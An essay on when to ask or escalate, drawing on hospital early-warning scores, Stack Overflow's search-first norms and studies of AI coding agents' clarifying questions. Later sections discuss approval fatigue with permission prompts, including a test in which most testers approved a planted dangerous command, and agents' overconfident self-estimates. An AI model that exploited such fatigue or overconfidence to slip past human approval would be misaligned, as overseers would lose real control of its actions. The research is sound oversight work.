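A list works well for obvious events, such as a cardiac arrest. But many patients get worse gradually, and each reading may look only slightly abnormal. An early-warning score combines those readings. In NEWS-2, the version NHS England requires in acute hospitals, staff record breathing rate, oxygen level, any extra oxygen, blood pressure, heart rate, consciousness and temperature. They give each one up to three points, and a total of five or more is supposed to trigger an urgent review.

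A score can also make calling less embarrassing. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries and found that a "license to escalate" was among the things that helped staff call. A nurse quoted in *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* said that a score of five gave them the confidence to insist on an immediate review. Another said that doctors commonly react with "stop calling me". O'Neill and colleagues also found that fear, hierarchy and overconfidence kept some staff from calling even when the protocol told them to.

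The main drawback is the number of alerts. At Nottingham, a quarter of the 35,991 sets of readings taken outside office hours scored five or more, and 93.5% of those did not lead directly to a medical review. Many of the missing reviews were probably not mistakes, because some patients always have abnormal readings and others already had a treatment plan. If staff had called about every score that reached the threshold, the on-call doctors would have received nearly 50 calls a day about these patients instead of about three. Experienced nurses filtered the alerts, but Gonem and colleagues warn that filtering puts a heavy mental burden on nurses and risks alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings because so many are unimportant.

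The score also missed some patients, since about 15% of the urgent reviews were for patients who scored below five. Overall, 57.6% of reviews changed the patient's treatment, but only 38% did at a score of exactly five, a smaller share than at higher or lower scores. Gonem and colleagues suggest that staff often called at five because the protocol required it, whereas a call below five usually meant a nurse was worried.

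Staff can reduce the alerts by changing a patient's thresholds. *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* followed 416 inpatients for 24 hours. In that time, 46.4% reached at least one trigger and 14.4% had at least one call. For 17.3%, staff had modified a trigger so that it wouldn't require a call. This makes sense for someone whose blood pressure is always low, but a doctor quoted in *Developing a sociocultural framework of compliance* warned that changing too many limits too early can leave no margin between an alert and a real emergency.

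Scores probably work better when a team is ready to respond. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System*, a review of deaths in a department of gastrointestinal surgery, found fewer omissions in care after the hospital introduced such a system. The review counted failures to escalate as omissions.

### Seniors who make contact first

Even with lists and scores, the junior still has to phone the senior. If the senior rings or visits at a set time, the junior can mention a doubt without first deciding that it is worth a call.

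There is less evidence for this remedy. The nearest test is again the Harvard policy, which also aimed to have attending surgeons see their patients more regularly. The share of weekend patients who had gone more than 24 hours without an attending's visit fell from 61% to 33%. The hospitals introduced the visits and the list together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

*A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* found that supervisors on a medical ward gave some oversight routinely, however competent the trainee was. They also checked some work without the trainee knowing. Routine oversight has the advantage of not singling anyone out. The same study found that trainees could ask questions without changing how competent their supervisors thought they were, although most of the trainees who volunteered for the study were probably good already.

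### Triggers for agents

Fixed triggers are most useful when the one who should ask can't judge their own uncertainty. This may apply to AI agents, which sometimes miss gaps in their instructions and so don't ask about them. An agent's harness can check for a listed event however confident the model seems. With the quarterly report, it could require a question whenever the recipients differ from last quarter's, or when two files give different dates for the same quarter. A resident can ignore a pocket card, but software can enforce the rule, much as some harnesses require approval before certain actions.

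The first trigger might stop the report from going to the wrong team, but it would not prevent a wrong sales figure. An agent should therefore still be free to ask when no trigger applies, as the residents were.

The comparison with hospitals has other weaknesses. A trigger helps doctors and nurses partly by giving them an excuse to call, which an agent doesn't need. Early-warning scores also rely on readings, such as pulse, that researchers have checked against deaths and cardiac arrests, and office tasks have no obvious equivalent. More than four in ten of the Nottingham reviews changed nothing, but hospitals can justify that because a missed call may kill somebody. A manager who found four in ten of an agent's questions pointless would probably turn the questions off.

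## What should be looked up before anyone is asked?

An asker should first look up anything that is probably written down somewhere accessible, as long as finding it takes less effort than answering the question would. Hospitals want junior doctors to call sooner, but online programming communities get more questions than their volunteers want to answer, so they expect newcomers to search first.

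### From FAQ lists to Stack Overflow

On Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, regulars compiled lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) so they wouldn't have to answer them again whenever new people arrived. Some groups also had posting rules. The Answer Gang, volunteers who answered technical questions, drew on the rules of a Usenet group about the programming language Perl for their own guide to asking questions, updated in 2003.

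The best-known version of this norm is Raymond and Moen's *How To Ask Questions The Smart Way*, which dates from 2001 according to *5 ways to answer questions the open source way*. Raymond and Moen say that before asking, a person should search the forum's archives and the web, read the manual and the FAQ, experiment, ask a skilled friend and, if they can program, read the source code. The question should show that they did this and, better still, what they learned. Even a failed search is worth reporting, because others then learn which searches are useless.

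The guide also tells people to state their goal before describing the step they are stuck on. Someone who asks only how to make a drawing program's colour picker accept a certain kind of number may never learn that another tool would do the whole job better.

Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, built much of this into a website. Its users can close a question as a duplicate and link it to the earlier one. They also expect a question about faulty code to include a minimal reproducible example. The University of Virginia Library's *Ask Better Code Questions (and Get Better Answers) With Reprex* defines this as code that is self-contained, includes nothing irrelevant, and runs as soon as it is pasted. *Stack Overflow question checklist* (2012) adds that anyone who posts about a problem less than ten minutes after noticing it probably hasn't done enough research.

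### Why answerers insist on it

Most of the people answering are unpaid. Raymond and Moen say that expertise is abundant but time to respond is scarce, and report that some contributors to popular projects stopped giving support because the useless email became unbearable. Asking on a public list spreads the work across more people, and the answer can help everyone who has the same problem later. Repeated questions also show developers which parts of their documentation confuse people. But once the answer is in the archive, another duplicate mostly takes up a volunteer's time.

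Effort also helps an answerer tell whether a stranger is stuck or lazy. A stranger who has cut a long program down to the dozen lines that fail has done work a lazy person wouldn't bother to do. That work can also lead them to the answer. According to tidyverse's *Reprex do's and don'ts*, advice for users of the programming language R, people solve their own problem 80% of the time while preparing a good example. That figure is a rule of thumb, but most programmers will recognise the experience.

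### What the norm costs newcomers

The rule is hardest for the people who know least. *The Minimal Reprex Paradox* (2017), by a software developer who had asked users for minimal reproducible examples perhaps 500 times, points out that beginners don't know what information to provide. A person has to partly understand a fault before they can cut a program down to the lines that cause it.

The tone can make it worse. Raymond and Moen call people who won't do their homework "losers" and readers who expect personal help from them "idiots". Jeff Atwood, who later co-founded Stack Overflow, mocked the guide's opening insult and its 10,289 words in his Coding Horror post *Don't Ask Us Questions. We'll Just Ignore You*.

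Stack Overflow then acquired a similar reputation. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) reports that established users complained about "help vampires", who asked questions they could have answered themselves with a little effort. The paper treats a rise in unanswered, deleted and moderated questions as a sign of falling quality, though stricter moderation could also produce that rise. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), relying on Wikipedia, mentions a study of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no reply or an unexplained negative score. There is no matching figure for experienced users, so this doesn't show that newcomers were singled out.

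Newcomers to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help to improve, face related difficulties. Steinmacher and colleagues reviewed the research and found 15 barriers, which *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) lists in five groups: social interaction, newcomers' previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation, and technical hurdles. *Newcomer Candidate* (2020) gives outdated documentation, too much documentation and unclear code comments as examples of documentation barriers. Telling newcomers to read the documentation is poor advice when it has these problems.

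### Where the questions went

Programmers can now ask an AI model instead. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), Stack Overflow received 207,169 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, and 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In September 2026 it received 969.

The number had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many programmers blame the site's quick closures and rough tone. But it then fell below 18,000 in about two years, and AI is the more likely reason for a drop that fast. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) summarizes surveys in which the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

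Basic questions declined the most after ChatGPT's release. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified 54,600 Python programming questions in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. The number of advanced questions almost certainly fell too, since the site's total volume dropped by more than 95% over those three years. Newer users also account for most of the early fall, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). AI now seems to answer many of the questions that people used to be scolded for asking.

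It is hard to say how much the scolding mattered. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) notes that ChatGPT is polite and answers everything, but also that it is faster. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the Reddit communities it examined, while an earlier estimate for Stack Overflow was a 25% fall. If people only wanted speed, Reddit should have lost more questions. But programming questions may suit a chatbot unusually well, and another study found an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities.

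An answer from a chatbot is private, so it doesn't help the next person. KIberblick describes teams in which people put the same question to their own agents five times and get five slightly different answers. The public archives may also be getting weaker. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors in which the most reputable withdrew at an accelerating rate. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) found that the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours on a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, though a slump in cryptocurrencies may have contributed. An agent that searches these archives will find fewer recent answers.

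### A standard for an agent's question

Stack Overflow (2026) has since adapted its norm for agents in a service it launched in June. An agent searches first and posts a question only if the search doesn't find an adequate answer. The question must state what the agent tried, what failed and what obstacle remains. A person must then approve the post, as InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) explains.

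That service deals with technical problems that another agent may already have solved. An agent working for a manager often needs a decision instead, and the manager isn't an unpaid stranger. For that situation, the norm becomes something like this:

- Search the sources that are within reach and that the task gives the agent good reason to read.
- Say briefly what the search covered and found.
- Name the decision that depends on the answer.
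- Offer the likely options, and say what will happen if nobody replies.

The last item differs from the advice of Raymond and Moen, who prefer raw symptoms to the asker's theories because a person with a broken program has often misread the problem. A manager choosing between two teams has nothing to diagnose and can answer in one word.

Reporting the search also has a different purpose for an agent than for a programmer, which is to let the user notice a bad source, such as a finance calendar from before the firm changed its fiscal year. A programmer's report is evidence of effort because searching is tedious for a person. An agent searches quickly and can write "I checked the archive" without having checked it, so the user needs the harness's record to confirm the claim.

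Suppose the agent at the retailer responds to "Send the quarterly report to the team" with this: "Could you clarify which dates you mean, which team should get the report, how they would like to receive it and what format you prefer?" This is polite, but it gives the manager four things to answer. The finance calendar, the last report and each team's past messages would have settled three of them. After a search, the agent could write:

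> The first-quarter report (February to April, going by this year's finance calendar) is ready, in the same format as last quarter's. Your last report went to finance and the one before it to regional sales, and I found nothing about who gets this one. Should I email it to finance, post it in the regional sales channel, or both? I'll keep it as a draft until you reply.

Here the agent waits by default, because it can't take back a report once the wrong team has read it. If it were unsure only about the colour of a chart, it could choose a colour, say so and carry on.

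The new version is more than twice as long as the old one, and Rowsey found that longer questions on Stack Overflow did worse. The evidence should therefore take up about a sentence, with the full list of searches left in the record. The message should also state any unusual constraint. *Writing the perfect question* recommends this to programmers because it is annoying to give a good answer and then learn that the asker isn't allowed to use it. If the agent has no access to the regional sales channel, it should say so before the manager picks that option.

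### Old documents and unwritten knowledge

Searching takes an agent little effort, but it uses computing time and keeps the user waiting. Stack Overflow gives the hypothetical example of an agent that spends 20 minutes on a bug another agent fixed five minutes earlier. But an agent that skips the search also uses extra tokens when it lacks context, and agents detect few of the gaps in a request before they start exploring.

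A bigger difficulty is that the files may be wrong or lack the answer. For *LACY*, Kara, İsmail and colleagues (2026) worked for over a year with Beko, a home appliance maker, on how its new developers learn the firm's software. Documentation was minimal and quickly went out of date, because developers often changed the code without updating the documents. Only one or two people understood some critical parts of the code, and they took that knowledge with them when they left. Senior developers spent 10 to 20 hours on each new hire, often repeating themselves. The new hires still hesitated to ask questions, partly because they didn't know what to ask or whom.

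Kara and colleagues then tested guided tours of an old finance system. Learners scored 83% on a quiz after tours that experts helped write, and 57% after tours that AI wrote alone. This suggests that experts knew useful things the AI couldn't get from the code. But when experts assessed the learners' understanding, the two groups scored nearly the same (79% and 76.8%), so the quiz may have favoured what the experts chose to explain.

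An agent should therefore check how old a document is and whether anyone still maintains it. Checking the dates might have helped the workplace agent that Qadri and colleagues studied, which mistook old notes for settled policy. If two documents conflict and their dates don't show which one to follow, the agent has good reason to ask.

### When to stop searching

Another search is worth making as long as

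**p × Q > S**

where p is the chance that the search finds a reliable answer, Q is the trouble that the question would cause, and S is the cost of the search. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a question costs the manager two minutes and a search costs the equivalent of five seconds. A search is then worthwhile if it has more than about a 4% chance of success.

Each failure lowers the chance for the next search, because it makes it less likely that anyone wrote the answer down at all. If the answer exists in writing and each search has a 70% chance of finding it, the rule gives these limits:

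| What the agent needs to know | Chance that it is in writing | Searches before asking |
|---|---|---|
| When the financial year begins | 95% | 5 |
| Which format a team prefers | 50% | 3 |
| Which team the manager meant today | 10% | 1 |

This assumes that every search covers a new place. Rewording a query and running it on the same folder is much less likely to help, so an agent should count the places it has searched rather than queries or minutes. A ten-minute minimum might suit a programmer, but an agent can read dozens of files in that time.

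An agent can't know these probabilities exactly, but a rougher rule gives similar results. It should check the official source for that kind of fact, the last time somebody did the same task, and the conversation that the request came from. If one of these points to another document, the agent should read that too, and then stop searching. When it is clear from the start that only the manager can decide, and the reply may take hours, the agent should do one quick check, ask, and work on the rest of the report while it waits.

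Raymond and Moen ask people to post a note once they have solved their problem, so that others who search the archive can find the solution. An agent can likewise record the manager's reply, with the date, where later searches will find it.

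## What does an agent's question cost the user?

An AI agent's question interrupts the user, delays the work until the user replies, takes effort to answer, and may change how much the user trusts the agent. None of this burdens the agent, and embarrassment doesn't keep it from asking.

### Who pays and who benefits

An employee who asks a question bears all the embarrassment but shares the benefit with the rest of the firm. Suppose an analyst doesn't know which team should get the quarterly report, and asking would save the firm 30 minutes of fixing a mistake, including five minutes of the analyst's own time. The manager would need two minutes to answer, but the analyst would do ten minutes of extra work to avoid looking ignorant. So the analyst keeps quiet, and the firm loses a net 28 minutes.

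People can also ask too many questions, because the analyst's calculation leaves out the manager's two minutes. Someone who feels no embarrassment may ask far too many, like the "help vampires" that programmers on Stack Overflow complained about. Even when embarrassment does restrain people, it doesn't depend on how busy the other person is.

An agent that aims only at the best possible report has a reason to ask about anything that might improve it. It might ask the manager what colour the chart should be, even though dealing with the question takes two minutes and the answer could save only half a minute of editing. To prevent this, its designers have to include the burden on the user in the agent's goal. One method in *PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that work alongside people, trains the robot with a reward that includes a penalty for asking. Other researchers have tried telling an agent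 how busy its user is.

If an agent overestimates how much trouble a question causes the user, it will guess instead, and training that penalizes questions may be one reason agents guess as much as they do. Wrong guesses also make work for the user. Somebody has to notice that the report went to the wrong team, explain the mistake and apologize to the people who read it. The agent should weigh the trouble of a question against the likely trouble of going without the answer.

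### Interruption

Interruptions seem to hurt people more through stress than through lost time. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German students, play a human resources manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. The questions were about human resources in one round and about unrelated matters, such as hot dogs for the company party, in the other.

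| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (out of 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (out of 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People worked about 10% faster when someone kept interrupting them, without making more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that they sped up, and wrote less, to make up for the time they expected to lose. But the times in the table exclude the interruptions themselves, so people didn't necessarily finish the whole job sooner. They also reported more time pressure and effort after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work.

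Questions on the same topic as the work were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs, although office workers in an earlier field study had described same-topic interruptions as helpful. So an agent can't assume that its question will be less disruptive because it concerns the manager's own project. However, one agent is unlikely to ask something every two minutes. A manager who runs several agents at once might get questions at closer to that rate.

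Other experiments did find that interruptions slow people down. *Now where was I again?* (Medical Xpress, 2009) reports a Cardiff University study in which even a five-second interruption to a seven-step computer task slowed people's next step. Bailey and Konstan (2006) found that people interrupted in the middle of a task took longer, made more errors, and felt more annoyed and anxious than people interrupted between tasks. Their tasks included adding and counting, which people can't shorten the way they can shorten an email. That may be why their result differs from Mark and colleagues'.

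Timing also affects what people think of the software. In *If Not Now, When?*, Adamczyk and Bailey used the way people divide a task into steps to predict good and bad moments to interrupt them. Interruptions at the predicted best moments caused less annoyance, frustration and time pressure, and users also judged the system more favourably as a social partner. A question that can wait a few minutes for a better moment may therefore burden the user much less.

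### Waiting and answering

A question can delay a task by far longer than it takes to answer. If the agent stops three minutes into the quarterly report and the manager has just gone into a two-hour meeting, a five-second reply arrives two hours later. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this problem in the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asked for approval before every command and file change, so a user couldn't start a large task and walk away.

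Most of the time, the user is probably still there when the agent asks a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Waiting for an answer matters most in those long stretches, when the user has had time to turn to something else.

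People seem willing to answer quite a few easy questions. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), 53 people used a search system that asked questions to work out which product they wanted. They answered 11.4 questions per product on average, and half said afterwards that they would be willing to answer six to ten. But they were paid to take part and had nothing else to do, so a manager between meetings might give up much sooner.

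Answering can also help the user think. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested a programming assistant that asks users about design decisions. Nine participants said its questions raised points they hadn't thought of, and one estimated they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions. People who used Claude Code for comparison relied mainly on their own knowledge to notice decisions. The benefit depended on good questions, and a manager who only wants last quarter's report again may have no overlooked decisions to find.

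### Does an agent that asks seem less capable?

Asking two relevant questions doesn't appear to make an assistant look less capable, and users like being asked. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or renting an apartment. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options.

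Those who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant (5.3 out of 7, against 4.9) and felt that it understood them better (5.4 against 4.9). Trust didn't differ reliably between the groups. Participants didn't rate competence directly. The closest measure was their rating of whether the assistant could produce plans that reflected what people wanted, which averaged 5.4 with questions and 5.0 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

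The questions also saved some work later. People who answered them asked for changes to 40% of the recommendations, compared with 54% in the other group, and fewer of their requests were about personal taste. They also spent about 46 seconds less reading and judging each recommendation. Zheng and colleagues didn't include the time spent answering questions in that figure, so it isn't a net saving.

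But people who had answered questions also checked the recommendations less carefully. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a requirement the person had in front of them. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who hadn't. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76% against 61%), so part of the change was useful.

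Most of the extra mistakes people accepted were on points the assistant had asked about. They accepted the recommendation 60% of the time when the error concerned one of those points and 43% of the time when it concerned something else, which is close to the 39% for people who weren't asked anything. Perhaps the question made them feel the matter was settled. The recommendation also followed their stated preference on those points, which would make it more appealing, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an agent that asks the manager which team should get the report should check the rest of what it knows about that team with extra care, because the manager may not check it.

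Trust may suffer more when an agent asks too little early on. The people Qadri and colleagues interviewed thought an agent should earn its independence gradually. Claude Code's users seem to grant it this way. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they haven't stopped supervising it. The same question might reassure a manager in the first week and irritate them a year later.

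### How often an agent in everyday use stops to ask

Anthropic also measured how often Claude Code asks for clarification across 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupt it more on complex tasks, but the increase is smaller.

The next table lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column is an estimate of what each kind of stop requires, and isn't part of Anthropic's data.

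| Reason for stopping | Share | What the user probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Read the options and pick one |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Run something and report what happened |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Explain what they meant |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Find them, or ask someone else |
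| To get approval before acting | 11% | Say yes or no |

Counting an agent's questions gives only a rough idea of the burden on the user. Picking an approach might take ten seconds, while getting a password from another department might take a day.

Anthropic suggests the doubling may mean that Claude Code has some sense of when it is unsure. But a complex task also contains more decisions, so an agent that asked about the same fraction of them would ask more often. Anthropic adds that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. It says features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval before starting, may also affect the figures. The data cover one product, used mostly for programming, in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude itself sorted the stops into categories. Anthropic also trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, so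 other companies' agents may behave differently.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code suggest that it also asks too little. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably giving information that Claude Code should have asked for, though others were simply correcting its mistakes.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. The study didn't measure clarification again, but if these habits reflect what people want, they would rather be asked about the goal than the method. However, they may leave the method to Claude simply because it doesn't ask.

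### When people stop reading the questions

Each question can also make the user less attentive to the next one. The clearest evidence comes from permission prompts, which the harness shows before an action whether or not the model is unsure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these prompts, and describes the result as approval fatigue, meaning that people stop looking closely at what they approve. Gomes and McPeak make the same point about Cursor, another programming tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

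A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most of the actions are probably safe and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97% and describes a better test of whether people are reading. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

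Repetition can explain only part of this, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They were also working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what fatigue would produce, and it resembles the alert fatigue that worried researchers at the Nottingham hospitals.

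Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips them or told Claude Code not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. An agent that asks too many unimportant questions can therefore lose the chance to ask an important one.

People may be more attentive when a question needs some thought. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, so the gap isn't an exact measure of how carefully people read them. But it does suggest that the 93% figure is little help in predicting how users would treat a question such as "Should this go to finance or regional sales?" Reviewing one plan can also replace dozens of prompts, which is why Anthropic introduced Plan Mode.

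### Users give incomplete answers

Even a user who reads the question may not give the agent what it needs. Researchers often test agents with a second AI model playing the user, which tends to be unrealistically helpful. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *From Questions to Decisions*, using a test called Ask2Decide.

In each of the 43 planning tasks, the agent receives a short request and some incomplete records. The person making the request, called the operator, has notes on facts missing from the records. For example, an agent planning rides for two vehicles may not know that the first has to be back by 10:00. The operator answers only questions about a specific thing, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?" The agent then submits a plan, which it can revise up to twice if the operator rejects it.

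Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks and producing 321 replies. When the agent had submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary AI operator left out that fact 7% of the time. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters compared with the AI operator's 35.

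An agent that is bad at asking questions can look good when the answerer is ideal. If the agent asks nothing and sends a plan that brings the first vehicle back at 11:00, the AI operator will usually reply that it has to be back by 10:00, and the agent can fix the plan without having worked out what to ask. A person might just say "That won't work." With such an AI operator, a test that scores only the final plan would give the agent credit for the operator's helpfulness.

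However, the effect on final results was small in this experiment. With the same agent on the same tasks, 7.6% of final plans were unusable with human operators and 6.1% with the ordinary AI operator. The agent had two chances to revise, and it can infer from any rejection that something is wrong, even without the reason. Tang and colleagues therefore score the first plan separately, and they built a more realistic AI operator that leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time.

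With that operator, four AI models produced unusable first plans on 58% to 98% of the tasks. One of them, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked fewer than one question per task on average. After revisions, its share of tasks with unusable plans fell from 98% to 58%. Judging it only by its final plans would greatly overstate how well it found things out.

The test also shows how many questions waste the user's time. Tang and colleagues paired facts that change the best plan with similar ones that don't, such as a required return time for the second vehicle when the best plan already meets it. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest of the four models, asked about 11 questions each time, all of which a real dispatcher would have had to answer. It learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the similar ones that didn't.

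Tang and colleagues gave the human operators, who weren't real dispatchers, the relevant facts, a check on whether each plan worked, and optional hints about which note a question concerned. A real dispatcher might forget a fact that nobody had written down, or might explain more because a bad plan would disrupt their own work. The 43% could therefore be too low or too high for a real office, but it suggests that agents shouldn't count on a full explanation. If the manager replies to a wrong report with only "That's not it", the agent has to interrupt again to find out whether the problem is the dates or the team.

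## How can an agent work out whether and when to ask?

An agent should ask when the mistake it might otherwise make would, on average, cause more trouble than the question. This rule comes from decision theory, where the value of information is how much learning something before acting is expected to improve the outcome. The agent should usually ask early, before it has done much work that depends on the answer.

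### The basic rule

Suppose the agent at the retailer has a best guess about which team should get the quarterly report. Three quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the guess is right.
- L is the loss if the guess is wrong, such as the time people spend noticing and repairing the mistake.
- c is the cost of the question to the user, including the interruption and the wait.

If the agent acts on its guess, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks and gets a clear answer, it avoids the mistake but the user pays c. The agent should therefore ask when

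**(1 − p)L > c**

The left side is the value of the information. Only the chance of being wrong counts, because an answer that confirms the guess doesn't change what the agent does.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the report should go to finance, and answering a question takes the manager 5 minutes. If sending it to the wrong team would lead to 60 minutes of corrections and apologies, asking would save an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent is also 80% sure about the colour of a chart, and a wrong colour takes 2 minutes to fix, asking would save an average of only 0.4 minutes. The agent should pick a colour and mention its choice when it delivers the report.

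The break-even value of p is 1 − c/L. For the team, that is 1 − 5/60, or about 92%, and the agent should ask whenever it is less sure than that. The chart has no break-even point because L is smaller than c, so guessing is better than asking even if the guess is sure to be wrong.

This assumes that the reply settles the matter, but as Tang and colleagues found, people often reject a wrong plan without saying what would correct it. If q is the chance that the reply settles the matter, and the agent otherwise falls back on its guess, the rule becomes

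**q(1 − p)L > c**

With q at 50%, the question about the team is worth 6 minutes instead of 12, and the break-even confidence falls from 92% to 83%. Decision theorists call the value of a fully reliable answer the expected value of perfect information, and the value of an unreliable one the expected value of imperfect information. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) applies both ideas to measurements in buildings.

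The agent doesn't need exact figures. If the manager's reply is reliable, the agent should ask about the team regardless of whether a mistake would waste 30 minutes or three hours.

### Overconfidence

An error in p can do more damage. Suppose the agent is 95% sure about the team, but its guesses of this kind are right only 80% of the time. Asking seems as if it would save 3 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes the question takes, so the agent guesses. It actually loses 12 minutes on average by guessing, and because it is confident, it has no reason to notice the error.

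AI agents tend to be overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model had solved each of 100 programming tasks. After reviewing the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Before the work began, Gemini's average estimate was 99%. An agent that confident would ask a 5-minute question only if a mistake would waste more than 500 minutes.

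Developers can rescale the estimates using past results, so that "73%" becomes something closer to 35%. This almost eliminated the average error for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its estimates barely separated successes from failures, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. After rescaling, its estimate for nearly every task would be about 35%, so whether it asked would depend almost entirely on the stakes. Waiting for confidence to drop doesn't help much either, because Claude's confidence fell over the course of 97% of its runs, by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that an agent trained against real outcomes got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail.

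These estimates also don't distinguish a hard task from an unclear request. An agent may expect to fail because a bug is hard to fix, even though the request is clear, and asking the user won't help. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the action it is about to take, and its doubt about whether the request is complete. The agent asks if the doubt passes a set threshold.

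Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. On the household tasks, the method scored 73% higher for asking at the right times than a method with a single confidence number, and 36% higher than one that also kept a record of past confidence. The improvement needs only a change to the prompt. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for L, so the agent would ask about a doubtful chart colour as readily as about a doubtful recipient.

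### One algorithm, step by step

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the rule into a procedure that an agent can follow while it works, with no extra training. To see how it works, suppose the agent is unsure about both the team and whether the manager wants the full report or a one-page summary. It gives the four combinations these made-up probabilities:

| | Full report | Summary |
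|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40% | 20% |
| Regional sales | 30% | 10% |

Choosing the wrong team costs 60 minutes, choosing the wrong version costs 10, and a question costs 5. The procedure then goes like this:

1. The model lists what the user might mean and gives each possibility a probability, as in the table.
2. It finds the best action without asking. Here that is to send the full report to finance. There is a 40% chance that the team is wrong (24 minutes on average) and a 30% chance that the version is wrong (3 minutes), for an expected loss of 27 minutes.
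3. It writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "Finance or regional sales?" and "Full report or summary?"
4. For each question, it imagines every possible answer, updates the probabilities, and finds the best action it could then take. It averages the results according to how likely each answer is. Knowing the team would save 24 minutes, and knowing the version would save 3.
5. It subtracts the cost of asking. The question about the team comes out at 19 minutes, and the one about the version at −2.
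6. It asks the question with the highest result, if that result is above zero. Otherwise it acts.
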